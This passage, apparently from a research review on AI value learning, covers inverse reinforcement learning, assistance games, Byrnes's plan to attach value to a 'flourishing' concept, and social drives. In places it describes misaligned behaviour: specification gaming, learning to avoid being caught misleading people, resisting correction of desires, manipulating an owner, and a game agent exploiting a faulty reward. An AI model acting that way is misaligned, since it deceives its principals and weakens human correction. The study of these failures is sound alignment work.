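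Their example is Alice, who wants a coffee and can get it from a bakery or a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a closed courtyard, which she can reach only by walking through a building that looks locked but isn't. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the robot starts with a 50% probability that she prefers the bakery. It assumes that she follows her preference 90% of the time when she thinks both places are open to her, and that there is a 60% chance she doesn't know the building is unlocked. On day one, she buys fast food. On day two, she is in another part of town, where a branch of the bakery is easy to reach, and she goes there.

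Reward-only inference ignores what she knew. Fast food on day one has a probability of 0.1 if she prefers the bakery and 0.9 if she doesn't, so the probability that she prefers the bakery falls to 0.10. Day two is equally strong evidence in the other direction and brings it back to 0.50, so the robot has learned nothing about her preference.

Joint inference considers four possibilities:

| Alice's preference and knowledge | Probability at the start | Chance of fast food on day one | Chance of the bakery on day two | Product |
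|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers the bakery, knows the way through | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.018 |
| Prefers the bakery, doesn't know | 0.3 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.270 |
| Prefers fast food, knows the way through | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.018 |
| Prefers fast food, doesn't know | 0.3 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.030 |

After day one, the two bakery rows account for 0.32 of a total of 0.80, so the probability that she prefers the bakery is 0.40. After day two, they account for 0.288 of 0.336, which gives 0.86. The probability that she didn't know about the building has also risen, from 0.60 to 0.89. The robot can now help by telling her that the door is open.

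### Testing the joint inference

Rane and colleagues give a limit on how much a robot can lose by ignoring construals:

loss ≤ D × γ R_max / (1 − γ)²

The loss is the difference in real-world value between the policies the robot would learn with and without construals. R_max is the size of the largest reward. D, which ranges from 0 to 2, is the person's worst error in predicting what happens next, measured as the total difference between the true probabilities and the ones she imagines. If D is 0.1 and R_max is 1, the limit on the loss is 9 when γ is 0.9 and 990 when γ is 0.99, so the possible loss grows quickly as distant consequences matter more.

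The formula gives an upper bound, which is too high to be informative when the misunderstanding is serious. Alice is certain that the door will stop her when it would certainly let her through, so D is 2. With γ at 0.9, the bound is 180, but rewards no larger than 1 cannot produce a difference of more than 20.

The simulations provide more direct evidence. The researchers turned the city into mazes, with blue blocks for buildings and light-blue notches for unlocked ways through. Each simulated walker preferred either a pink or a yellow goal, and either used the notches or overlooked them. All four kinds of walker went through three mazes. Both methods did well when the walker used the notches. The walker who preferred pink but overlooked the notches was harder, because she could reach the pink goal in only one maze and settled for yellow in the other two. Reward-only inference gave high confidence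 to yellow as her preference, while joint inference correctly identified pink.

A hundred people then watched replays of the same walks and judged what each walker preferred and whether she had realised she could use the notches. In the hard case, 70% correctly identified her preference, and in the other three cases 98% or 99% did. Their average judgements correlated at 0.97 with joint inference and 0.76 with reward-only inference, but each correlation was calculated from only four data points.

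The instructions had also told participants that some walkers don't pay attention to notches, and that everyone picks their preferred goal if they think they can reach it. So the experiment shows that people can reason about construals when someone points them out, which is easier than thinking of them unprompted. The researchers also gave the algorithm both possible construals. They acknowledge that a short hand-written list would not be enough in the real world.

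Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, applied the idea to driving. They assumed that the robot knows what drivers want and asked whether it could infer what drivers tend to overlook. For example, someone who has driven for years in North Dakota may watch for ice, while someone from southern California may not.

The researchers first simulated a driver who tended to ignore ice and gave standard IRL 100 of the driver's trips. They also gave it the true rewards and let it add a bonus for driving on ice. Its best imitation was more erratic than the original driver and sometimes didn't reach the destination. It also mostly used one of two ice patches that the original driver had crossed about equally often. In this case, no bonus for ice could make up for the wrong assumption about the driver's attention.

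They then took ten traffic scenes recorded by Waymo, a self-driving car company, and simulated 215 drivers with different habits of attention. Their method recovered each driver's habits from about twelve minutes of driving. A simpler simulation had shown that some habits are harder to detect than others. Nearly every driver pays attention to a parked car straight ahead, so a slight tendency to ignore parked cars rarely affects the route.

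These results show that the calculation can work in realistic traffic, but it recovered the habits only of simulated drivers built on the same theory of attention. Each driver also kept a single construal for the whole trip. The researchers leave to future work tests on human drivers and the harder task of inferring rewards and attention together. A robot that knows what its owner overlooks could also use that knowledge to manipulate her.

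### Why behaviour can't settle the question

All these methods assume that people are trying, however clumsily, to get what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied what happens without that assumption. In their model, a person's planner, p, turns her reward function, R, into behaviour, and includes all her biases and limitations. The robot sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R), and has to infer both p and R from it.

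Suppose the robot knows π completely and can predict everything the owner will ever do. At least four explanations still fit perfectly:

- She wants R and is good at getting it.
- She wants the opposite, −R, and always makes the worst choice by her own standards.
- She wants to do exactly what she does at each moment, and succeeds.
- She wants nothing at all, and simply behaves this way.

The second explanation works because two minus signs cancel. The planner −p does with any reward function what p would do with its negative, so (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π. More observation can't help, since the robot already knows what she would do in every situation. Whatever it does for her, its choice would be at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake under some reward function that fits her behaviour.

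When explanations fit equally well, the usual approach is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. A program that picks the highest-scoring action is about as long as one that picks the lowest, so simplicity doesn't distinguish R from −R. It may even favour the third and fourth explanations, which require little more than a description of her behaviour. A sensible explanation also has to specify which of her actions are mistakes and how large they are. If this takes an extra 100 bits, and each bit halves the prior probability, the sensible explanation starts out about 10³⁰ times less likely than the absurd ones.

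Armstrong and Mindermann proved the result about R and −R for any reasonable programming language, but they only conjecture that sensible explanations are more complex. Their main reasons are that human biases are very detailed, and that centuries of thought about rationality have produced no simple recipe for separating people's values from their mistakes.

Yet nobody who sees Alice at the bakery concludes that she hates it. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this to shared assumptions about minds that people could not have learned from behaviour alone. Infants already expect agents to pursue their goals efficiently, which rules out an Alice who always does the opposite of what she wants. The 90% figure in the bakery calculation builds in the same assumption. Changing it to 10% lowers the probability that she prefers the bakery from 0.86 to 0.14, given the same two days. Both versions assign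 her actual choices the same overall probability, 0.336, so those choices don't favour either version. The models of temptation, short planning and limited attention add detail to this assumption but still depend on it.

Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative because they determine what counts as a mistake. One observer of the smoker might think she wants to quit and that each cigarette is a lapse. Another might think she wants to smoke and talks about quitting to please her family. The two observers could agree about everything she has done and will do, and still disagree about whether a helpful robot should hide the cigarettes. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that we can't infer what ought to be from what is alone.

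People's judgements on such questions also vary. Armstrong and Mindermann cite one study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and another in which question order changed how people described their own values. Anyone who builds human assumptions about minds into a robot therefore has to decide whose assumptions to use.

### Inferring values from other values

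Even a robot with suitable assumptions will see only a small part of what its owner cares about. de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, points out that he would hate to find a scorpion in his bedroom, although he has never had occasion to show it. Theory of mind is the ability to work out other people's beliefs and wants. People can use it to predict that a stranger would dislike the scorpion too, because a scorpion threatens other things that people value, such as their health. His proposal is that machines should do the same and infer values from other values as well as from behaviour:

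V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

V(o) is the total value that a person places on an outcome o, and r(o) is how much she values o for its own sake. Impact(o, x) is how much better or worse she expects things to go with respect to x if o happens. Suppose a woman rates having the flu at −100 and an injection at −1, and believes that a vaccine would cut her risk of flu from 10% to 4%. The expected harm from flu falls from 10 to 4, so she values being vaccinated at −1 + 6 = 5.

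A standard IRL system that observes her at the clinic may conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself. It would then have no basis for predicting that she will wash her hands more often in winter. A system that infers why she went could predict this, because washing her hands also reduces her risk of flu.

The proposal is a philosophical argument with a formula, and de Font-Reaulx reports no experiment. False beliefs also pose a problem for it. If the woman wrongly believes that the vaccine does nothing, its value to her is −1, and she will refuse it. If she knew the true risks, its value to her would be 5, given her dislike of flu. De Font-Reaulx asks whether an AI should go by what a person wants or by what she would want if her beliefs were accurate, but leaves the question open.

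### Letting the person teach

The robot doesn't have to infer everything by watching, because its owner can teach it and it can ask her questions. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as a game for two players. At each step the human takes an action a_H, the robot takes an action a_R, and both receive the same reward:

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

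The parameter θ (theta) stands for what the human wants, which only the human knows. The robot's goal is always to increase the human's reward, so a robot that learns that its owner wants coffee in the morning will make coffee for her rather than try to get some for itself.

The game gives the human a reason to teach. In the paper's example, she can make two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then the robot can make either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to her and a staple 0.51. Making two staples would earn her the most on her own turn, 1.02, but the robot would then assume that she much prefers staples and make 90, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, she earns 0.02 less on her turn, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The most efficient demonstration is therefore not always the most helpful, and a robot that assumes its owner is just being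 efficient may misread her when she is trying to teach.

In simulations with 500 randomly chosen reward functions, robots learned more from demonstrations designed to teach than from efficient ones. They also did best with a moderate rationality parameter. A robot that modelled the demonstrator's behaviour as random learned nothing, while one that modelled it as perfect couldn't distinguish between reward functions with the same best route.

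Teaching doesn't remove the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann found. The owner's lessons and answers are behaviour too, so the robot still has to assume that she is honest and knows what she wants.

Two papers from July 2026 examine how quickly a person and a robot can learn to understand each other. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, identify a class of games in which the robot can learn the person's goal from one action. When several actions are equally good for the task, a robot using standard inference learns nothing from which one the person picks, a limit the researchers call an inference ceiling. If she picks the one that best signals her goal, and the robot expects her to, it can identify the goal immediately. They tested this on a simple block-building task. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) considers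 partners who have no common language and must learn each other's signals over many rounds. Its efficient algorithms achieve a reward close to or above 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of what the best pair of policies would have achieved. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held belief about the limits of computation is wrong.

The largest practical test is AssistanceZero, an assistant that helps a player build a house in the video game Minecraft without seeing the plan. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained a neural network to predict the finished house and the player's next action, and combined it with a search over possible moves. The assistant also needed a simulated human to practise with, so the researchers compared several with recordings of five real players. A lower prediction error is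 better:

| Simulated human | Error in predicting people who built alone | Share of the house built in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Noisily rational | 12.23 | 99% |
| Trained to plan for reward | 6.85 | 100% |
| Trained to imitate people | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation combined with planning | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The noisily rational model, the standard assumption in IRL, predicted people worst and built much faster than people did. Imitation predicted individual actions best, but its small errors accumulated and slowed it down. The researchers chose the combination of imitation and planning, which predicted people almost as well as imitation did and built at nearly human speed.

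Real players needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than they did alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. It also learned from corrections. When it had built the walls too high and a player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

The game showed the players a transparent blueprint of the house, so they knew exactly what they wanted, which a household robot's owner often doesn't. Nothing tempted the players to build something else. Under those conditions, an assistant that predicts people well can also help them well. But as Evans and colleagues warned, a model could predict every cigarette the smoker has and still be wrong about what she values.

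## Attaching goals to concepts in the agent's world model

A robot that infers its owner's values from her behaviour has to assume which of her actions are mistakes. Its builder could instead start from the concepts the robot already has. A robot that has listened to people for long enough will have some concept of "human flourishing", because it needs one to make sense of what they say. The builder could find that concept in the robot's world model and make it the robot's main goal. The robot would learn how the world works before it was given this goal.

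### Byrnes's plan

Byrnes describes this approach in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI* (2023). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system with abilities as broad as a person's. Byrnes didn't know whether his plan would lead to a good future, but it was the least bad one he had in case someone published a working algorithm for a dangerously capable brain-like agent the next day.

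He starts with a person who becomes obsessed with the moon. Suppose a teenager's hero tells her that the moon is the best thing there is. She begins to gaze at it, collects moon-themed cards, and would be horrified by a plot to blow it up. On Byrnes's account, her value function has changed, so that any thought involving the moon now gets a high value. It makes little sense to call the moon itself good, since it isn't a plan that anyone could carry out, but brains attach values to concepts anyway. Byrnes thinks future agents may well do the same, which would let designers produce the effect deliberately:

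1. The agent learns a world model from video, speech and experience until it has a concept of human flourishing.
2. The designers look for the concept by recording which parts of the network become active when, for example, a character in a video says "human flourishing".
3. They check the candidate by studying when else it is active and what it connects to.
4. They edit the value function so that this activity gets a very high value, and perhaps set the value of everything else to zero.
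5. The agent goes on planning as before, but now prefers plans that activate the concept.

The edit has to come after the agent understands the concept and before it is willing and able to resist. Byrnes hopes there will be time between these two points. He suggests keeping the agent isolated and perhaps starting with passive prediction, so that it learns about people before it learns to act.

Most plans will match the concept only partly. Byrnes's simple model is that the value of a thought is a weighted average of the values of its parts:

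V(plan) = Σ wᵢ vᵢ

Here vᵢ is the value of concept i, and wᵢ is how large a part the concept plays in the agent's picture of the plan. If flourishing has a value of 10 and everything else has a value of 0, a plan's value is ten times the weight of flourishing in it. Suppose the household robot gives flourishing a weight of 0.5 in cooking its owner dinner, 0.1 in leaving her to eat crisps, and 0.6 in playing her a lecture on human flourishing. The plans' values are 5, 1 and 6, so the robot plays the lecture.

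Byrnes suspects that a plan to destroy something valuable would get a negative value, even though it involves the valued concept, because the agent pictures the thing as first present and then absent. The change in value counts, much as it does in a reward prediction error, so a fall from 10 to 0 would count as −10. He isn't sure of the details.

If everything else is set to zero, the robot might neglect to charge its battery. An all-knowing agent could work out each time that charging helps people flourish, but a real one needs shortcuts. Byrnes would therefore let the old values fade gradually while the agent learns new values for useful steps. The robot might then value a full battery for its own sake. He expects these learned values to stay weaker than the value placed on human flourishing, and hopes that they at least won't overwhelm it.

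Byrnes chose flourishing as his example because people can recognise it in real situations. He rejected "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought for longer, because the closest things to it in his own mind are philosophical blog posts. The concept "I am being helpful and open to correction" is hard to find in an agent because the designers would have to catch the agent being sincerely helpful, and an agent that was only pretending would look the same from outside.

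### Values as concepts with feelings attached

*Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) proposes that human values already have this form, which would make the plan more natural. It defines human values as concepts that group together situations in which a person has received rewards, so that she comes to value those situations for their own sake. In this account, the good or bad feeling attached to each concept encodes at least part of the brain's value function.

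Sotala offered this definition as an alternative to preferences, which reflect only what someone chooses. In one psychological test, children see a tray with five treats and a tray with two, and know that they will get the treats on the tray they don't point at. Three-year-olds often point at the five. Their choices alone would suggest that they prefer fewer treats, but the feelings they attach to "treats" would explain both why they point at the five and why they are disappointed to get the two.

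His evidence for the definition is suggestive. When the Deep Q-Network played *Space Invaders*, it represented game states of similar value in similar ways, even when they looked different. Human feelings also spread in a way that resembles value learning. Someone who fears snakes may turn down a trip to the zoo, then become anxious whenever a friend might suggest one.

A robot built on Sotala's idea would map what its owner finds rewarding, then her concepts and the feelings attached to them, and use the map to rank outcomes. For an unfamiliar situation, it would estimate how much reward she would get from living in it, and so how she would come to value it. That estimate alone might favour rewiring her brain to enjoy everything, so Sotala has the robot also judge its actions by her present values, which forbids the rewiring if it conflicts with them. Byrnes's plan is much cruder, since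 it attaches value to a concept in the robot's own world model without trying to copy hers.

Sotala acknowledged that his framework was not yet specific enough to make new predictions and didn't fully explain why people act against their own higher-order desires. He also focused on what people like, although they can want things they don't like. These gaps make it hard to explain why a smoker who wishes to quit keeps smoking.

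A related argument gives language a larger role. On this view, people learn most of their value concepts from their culture, through words such as "fair" and "cruel", and feelings then become attached to those concepts. A system trained on human writing would form similar concepts by default, so its builder would mainly have to connect them to its motivation. This is still a hypothesis about the brain. If it is right, such agents would share a human weakness, because feelings also spread between concepts that merely occur together. Propaganda exploits this, and an advertiser could perhaps shift the robot's goal by repeatedly pairing "flourishing" with a brand.

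### Finding the person instead of the concept

*Finding Goals in the World Model* (2022) proposes searching the world model for a particular person and inferring her goals. The design has four parts:

- A world model, which learns only to predict observations.
- An "Agentometer", which finds agents in the world model, with a program that recognises the operator (the person the system should serve) and estimates her policy.
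- A "Utiliscope", which works out what she probably wants from that policy.
- An action selector, which searches for actions whose predicted results she would value.

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning uses what a person has done. This system would also use everything in the world model that helps predict what she would do in situations that have never arisen, including what it has learned from psychology and from other people.

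The Utiliscope's calculation starts from a measure of how good the operator is at pursuing a candidate goal U:

g(U) = −log₂ Pr(a random policy does at least as well by U as hers does)

If one random policy in eight does as well, g is 3. The probability of each goal then depends on this measure and on K(U), the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the goal:

P(U) ∝ 2^(−K(U)) × 2^(g(U))

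Suppose the owner cooks a decent dinner but burns the onions. With invented numbers, the scores might be:

| What she might want | K, in bits | Random policies that do as well | g | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A good dinner | 20 | 1 in 2³⁰ | 30 | 1,024 |
| A ruined dinner | 21 | Nearly all | 0 | 0.0000005 |
| Nothing at all | 1 | All | 0 | 0.5 |
| Exactly these movements, burnt onions included | 60 | 1 in 2⁵⁰ | 50 | 0.001 |

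The good dinner wins because counting the burnt onions as a lapse in skill carries a smaller penalty than the 40 extra bits needed to describe burning them as a goal. The calculation avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's absurd explanations by assuming that people are fairly good at getting what they want. If she were such a bad cook that half of all random policies did as well, g for a good dinner would be 1, and "nothing at all" would win easily. The researchers accept the risk that, if people are poor at pursuing the goals they would endorse, the method will return a simple goal that they would reject. The researchers expect to find the best balance between simplicity and skill by testing simpler agents.

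The Agentometer may also find the wrong agents. A chess program has a simpler goal than any person and pursues it better, and by this measure even evolution or a thermometer might qualify as agents. The proposal draws on Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA (precursor detection, classification and assistance), which narrows the search to agents that helped cause the AI to exist. Kosoy's underlying theory also describes, in principle, how to derive a list of the programs running in the world from an agent's beliefs. A program counts as running if those beliefs rule out every output except the one it actually produces.

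*Finding Goals in the World Model* leaves out most of this machinery, so it offers no way to find a person inside a neural network or to replace her policy there with a random one, which the formula for g requires. The researchers tried the calculation only on a toy example with short lists of possible goals, policies and environments. They later called finding and replacing agents the key difficulty. One reader asked why anyone who could do this would need the formula, since they could see which preferences became active in the model while it was talking to the operator, and use those. The objection seems right to me in practice only if those preferences are easy to read once found, and nobody has shown that either.

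### Telling the concept from its neighbours

Watching the network while someone says "human flourishing" may turn up the wrong concept, such as a person saying those words, or a person saying them in a video. Byrnes accepts that his plan could fail this way, so it includes a checking step. The checks need cases where only one of the candidate concepts applies. For example, a man who insists through tears that he is flourishing should activate "what people say is flourishing" but not flourishing itself, while a contented gardener who never uses the word should activate only flourishing. The designers can test only for similar concepts they have thought of, and an overall similarity score wouldn't reveal that the network's activity had been matched to the wrong one.

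The agent also has to distinguish the real world from videos. Byrnes thinks this might require training it in a robot body, which could make it slower and more expensive to build than its competitors.

*World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* makes the optimistic case that useful concepts reflect real patterns in the world, so different learners should arrive at similar ones (the natural abstraction hypothesis). Other parts of the agent must also be able to look concepts up, which should push the world model towards a consistent format. Researchers who worked out that format could then read the whole model at once.

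The essay acknowledges that the evidence is mixed. In one experiment, researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Prompts about the tower then produced answers set in Rome, but prompts about Rome didn't bring up the tower. Edits to facts about cheese didn't carry over to particular cheeses either. If an agent's concept of "flourishing" is scattered in the same way, raising the value attached to it in one place may leave it unchanged elsewhere. The essay predicts that more capable systems will need a unified model, because facts from one area keep mattering in another.

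Even if the designers find the right concept, the agent might deceive itself into believing that everyone is flourishing. Byrnes thinks it wouldn't, because it would judge that plan by its current values, just as someone who loves the moon wouldn't want to be tricked into thinking that the moon is a paper circle taped to the ceiling.

A reader objected that people often mistake a paper moon for the real one. For example, they value peace and harmony, then avoid every argument until the relationship can't be repaired. The reader added that someone who already makes this mistake will resist correction, because the real moon is much harder to protect and the paper one counts as the moon by her current values. Byrnes distinguished three failures: the designers attach value to the wrong concept, the agent's short-term desires override its long-term ones, or the agent is mistaken about how to get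 what it wants. He agreed that the last two could happen under his plan. The reader's objection still applies to some extent to the first, since a concept of happiness that includes forced smiles may pass every test until someone forces a smile.

### When the concept comes apart

An ontology shift is a change in the concepts of a world model that can leave a goal referring to nothing or to the wrong thing. Sotala gives an example from American law, which traditionally held that a landowner also owned the space above the land, without limit. Under this rule, once aeroplanes were invented, every flight across the country was a trespass against thousands of people. Congress declared the airways public, and in 1946 the Supreme Court upheld the change. People could revise the concept because they knew which of their interests land ownership served, and flights high overhead did little harm to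 those interests. An agent that had only a high value attached to "land ownership" would have lacked the knowledge to guide such a revision.

The concept of flourishing could split in the same way. Health, pleasure, freedom, friendship and much else usually go together closely enough for one word to cover them. New technology might let the agent offer people some of these at the expense of others. Byrnes also worries that the agent might prevent people from changing themselves into something that no longer matched its concept of a human. In his 2023 plan, he offers no answer beyond hoping that the agent settles such cases well.

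By August 2025, in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, he had become more pessimistic. He argues that a kind of illusion makes the plan look safer than it is. "Flourishing" partly means "good", so a person who asks whether some strange future counts as flourishing consults her own feelings about it. The concept seems to extend sensibly to new cases because she is applying her whole moral sense. The agent has only the associations it learned, so in a new case it might form a preference more or less at random, dislike every option and do nothing, or build new concepts that start with a value of zero and leave it indifferent to people.

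Designers could avoid this with a goal so precise that no discovery would make it ambiguous. Byrnes knows of no concept that would stay precise in every future the agent could bring about, be safe for a powerful agent to pursue single-mindedly, and still help protect society from other dangerous AIs.

One reader objected that Anthropic's Claude Opus could already reason in detail about somewhat unfamiliar moral cases, using intuitions it had picked up in training. The reader also argued that much of human morality comes from culture and deliberate reasoning, since people lived beside slavery for most of history without their social instincts turning them against it. Byrnes had anticipated part of this objection. He thinks the strange cases people put to language models aren't new to them, because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it. The modern world would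 be truly new to an ancient Egyptian, who might also think modern morality had gone badly wrong, so it isn't clear that people pass this test either. Byrnes later said he might have been thinking about the illusion wrongly.

Researchers also disagree about how bad the results would be. Some expect an agent with a distorted concept to wipe out humanity, while others expect it to drift gradually or produce a future that is good but not as good as it could have been. Byrnes leans towards the first view but calls his leaning "a vibe, without much of a crisp argument underneath it".

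### Shaping desires too little or too much

Even if the concept remains coherent, the desire may not last. An agent that keeps learning from rewards adjusts each value by the prediction error multiplied by a learning rate, α. Suppose the designers set the value of flourishing to 10, but the rewards that follow correspond to a value of 2. With α at 0.1, the value falls to about 3 after twenty updates, whereas with α at zero it stays at 10.

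In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes treats this as a choice between two dangers. A brain-like agent has one process that learns how the world works and another that edits its desires to match the reward function. If the second process runs for long enough, the agent's desires will closely match the reward function, including its errors. This is over-sculpting, and it leads to specification gaming, such as the agent forcing its owner to press the reward button.

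If the designers stop the editing process, they get under-shaping. The agent keeps whatever desires it had at that point, which may depend on the order of its experiences or even on the random seed used in training. Byrnes considers this a fairly minor problem. The major one is that the agent's concepts keep changing after the rewards have stopped correcting its desires. In these terms, goal misgeneralization comes from failing to update desires, and specification gaming comes from updates that make them worse.

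Byrnes doubts that stopping training at the right moment would avoid both problems. Engineers often stop training a network early so that it learns the simple pattern in its data before it fits the noise. He argues that this may not work for desires, because the intended desire need not be simpler than the unintended one. For example, "don't mislead people" and "don't get caught misleading people" both require a model of what others believe. He expects an agent to learn the second first, since people get annoyed when they catch it misleading them.

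He therefore prefers to block particular updates and allow the rest. For the flourishing plan, the designers would alter the learning process so that the chosen desire could never fade and no other could become comparably strong. The agent could still learn to like a charged battery, but never as much as flourishing. This protects the desire from later rewards but not from an ontology shift.

The agent may also protect its own desires, by avoiding experiences that would change them or by altering its learning rate. Byrnes, for example, avoids cigarettes because he doesn't want to start craving them. Such protection helps if the agent's desires are good but makes bad ones much harder to correct. In an earlier essay, *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, he suggested that designers with good enough tools could find the agent's concept of "the process that edits my desires continuing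 undisturbed" and give that a high value too. They could also fix the value of "the reward signal itself" at neutral, so that the agent never came to want reward for its own sake. It may not want that anyway, because once its other desires predict rewards accurately, no prediction error remains to create a new one.

When people face unfamiliar situations, their feelings keep producing new rewards. Byrnes now works mainly on giving agents something similar, as in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*.

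### When there is no separate world model

Byrnes's plan assumes that the world model and the value function are separate, so that designers can find a concept in one and change its value in the other. Many agents have no such division. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that a sufficiently capable agent must still have learned to predict its surroundings, and that anyone who can query its policy can recover the predictions.

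Their proof covers agents that accept goals made up of as many as n steps in sequence, or a choice between such sequences. The agent must succeed at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, and P̂ is the estimate recovered from the agent's choices, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

In this method, researchers offer the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and observe which one it pursues. For example, they might ask a robot to pull a tablecloth repeatedly so that a glass falls either in at most 30% of pulls or in more than 30%. By varying this threshold and noting where the robot switches goals, they can estimate the probability it assigns to the glass falling.

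For an agent that handles 51-step goals at least 90% as well as the best possible agent, the error on an event with a 50% probability is at most about 11 percentage points. For an event with a 1% probability, the limit is about 2 points, twice the probability itself. The agent could therefore be very capable without having learned about a rare accident, such as a pan handle coming loose.

The theorem also requires that the environment have a finite number of states, that its rules not change, and that the agent be able to get from any state to any other and see everything relevant. A kitchen with a closed dishwasher breaks the last condition because the agent can't see inside it. The result also excludes agents that care only about the next step. Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent can act perfectly without its policy revealing anything about the transition probabilities.

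The method was tested in an artificial world with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption about competence. The recovered model still had a low average error and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The recovered model should improve as the agent becomes more capable, which helps anyone who wants to check the agent's plans. It helps Byrnes's plan less, because the method only recovers probabilities for states that the researchers have already defined. If their list doesn't include "the owner is flourishing", the method won't find it. The method also doesn't show where the agent stores the knowledge or whether the agent uses it to plan. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* suggests getting around the missing division by extracting the world model, discarding the rest of the agent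 and training a new policy aimed at the chosen concept, though the extracted model would still have to contain that concept.

Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, studied a model-free agent instead. They trained it for ten billion steps in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft, where it earned a point the first time it completed each of 22 tasks and gained or lost a tenth of a point as its health changed. They then altered one or two details of a scene and recorded how the value function's estimate changed. If the agent had learned only that diamonds are associated with reward, adding a diamond would always raise the estimate, whereas if it had learned the rules, a diamond would affect the estimate mainly when the agent carried the iron pickaxe needed to mine it.

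| What the estimates should show | Share of scenes where they did |
|---|---|
| A diamond with an iron pickaxe beats the other three combinations | 95.6% |
| Iron with a stone pickaxe beats the other three combinations | 87.7% |
| A ripe plant beats an unripe one | 99.3% |
| Nearby water matters most when health and water are both low | 82.3% |
| Nearby food matters most when health and food are both low | 83.2% |

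Random estimates would pass the first two tests about a quarter of the time, so the value function had clearly learned something about how the game works. It had also learned a misleading shortcut. The agent had no memory, and the items it carried were a good sign of how many rewards it had already collected. Giving it a late-game inventory lowered the estimates in 89.1% of the pairs of scenes tested. As a result, stone usually got a lower value when the agent had the pickaxe needed to collect it than when the agent didn't. A designer who raised the value of one concept in such a network could easily disturb the values of others, though Naderi and colleagues only read the values and didn't try to edit them. They could swap a diamond for a stone because the game represents each as a separate symbol, but a concept like flourishing has no such symbol to swap.

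The agent's behaviour showed that its values closely fit a faulty reward. In 69% of 10,000 games, it died by walking into lava, usually when its food, water or energy was running low. Lava ended the game without a penalty, while a slow decline would have reduced its reward by a tenth of a point for every unit of health lost. Naderi and colleagues trained another agent with a two-point penalty for dying. This agent stopped walking into lava and did much better at the two hardest tasks.

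## Giving the agent human-like social drives

Attaching a high value to "flourishing" sets an agent's desire only once, but the agent's concepts may later change. A builder could instead write a reward function that rewards the agent whenever someone is pleased and punishes it whenever someone is hurt. A built-in reward that depends on how other people are doing, or on what they think of the agent, is called a social drive. If the household robot had one, its owner's relief when it took a heavy pan from her would itself be a reward, and the robot would keep learning from such moments for as long as it ran.

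### A part that learns and a part that steers

Byrnes models these drives on the brain, which *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) divides into two parts. The Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, starts with random settings and learns during a person's lifetime. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, follows rules that the genes specify. It contains the innate drives, which serve as a reward function. *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an Asterisk essay that endorses this division, explains that a learning machine can learn almost anything, and the steering part determines what it has to learn.

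Genes can specify a circuit that responds to sugar on the tongue, but they can't directly specify one that responds to "my friend has lost her job". Each person has to learn what friends and jobs are, and the genes don't determine which neurons will represent them. The robot's builder has the same difficulty, because the robot has no concept of distress when she writes the reward function, and she doesn't know where in the network one will form.

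Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that empathy needs no dedicated mechanism. He thinks an agent that has learned to dislike its own injuries will also respond to other people's, as a natural consequence of how it learns about reward. Byrnes disagrees in *Against empathy-by-default*, arguing that being injured and seeing someone else injured are not very similar, and that brains easily learn different feelings about things that resemble each other, such as tofu and feta.

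Even a strong resemblance wouldn't make sympathy last. The robot isn't punished when its owner gets burned, so prediction errors would gradually weaken its dislike of the owner's burns, just as they could weaken a value attached to "flourishing". Lasting sympathy therefore needs its own reward signal.

### How a fixed circuit could respond to a friend's distress

Byrnes's proposed answer is a circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem, which he develops further in *Social drives 1* (2025). In simplified form, it works like this:

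1. Innate detectors respond to signs of another person, such as a face, a way of walking, the sound of speech or a soft touch.
2. A predictor learns which thoughts go with these signs. It can then signal "thinking of a person" even when nobody is there.
3. The brain learns concepts of its own emotions, and the Steering Subsystem can tell which concept is which because it has access to the bodily states that go with them.
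4. Thinking about a friend's distress briefly activates the brain's own concept of distress. Because the "thinking of a person" signal is on, the Steering Subsystem responds to the distress as someone else's and sends out a reward or punishment.

Two more things affect the result. One is whether the circuit has the other person down as a friend or an enemy. The other is physiological arousal, which tracks how important the person seems. A simple formula for the idea is

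r = f × a × e

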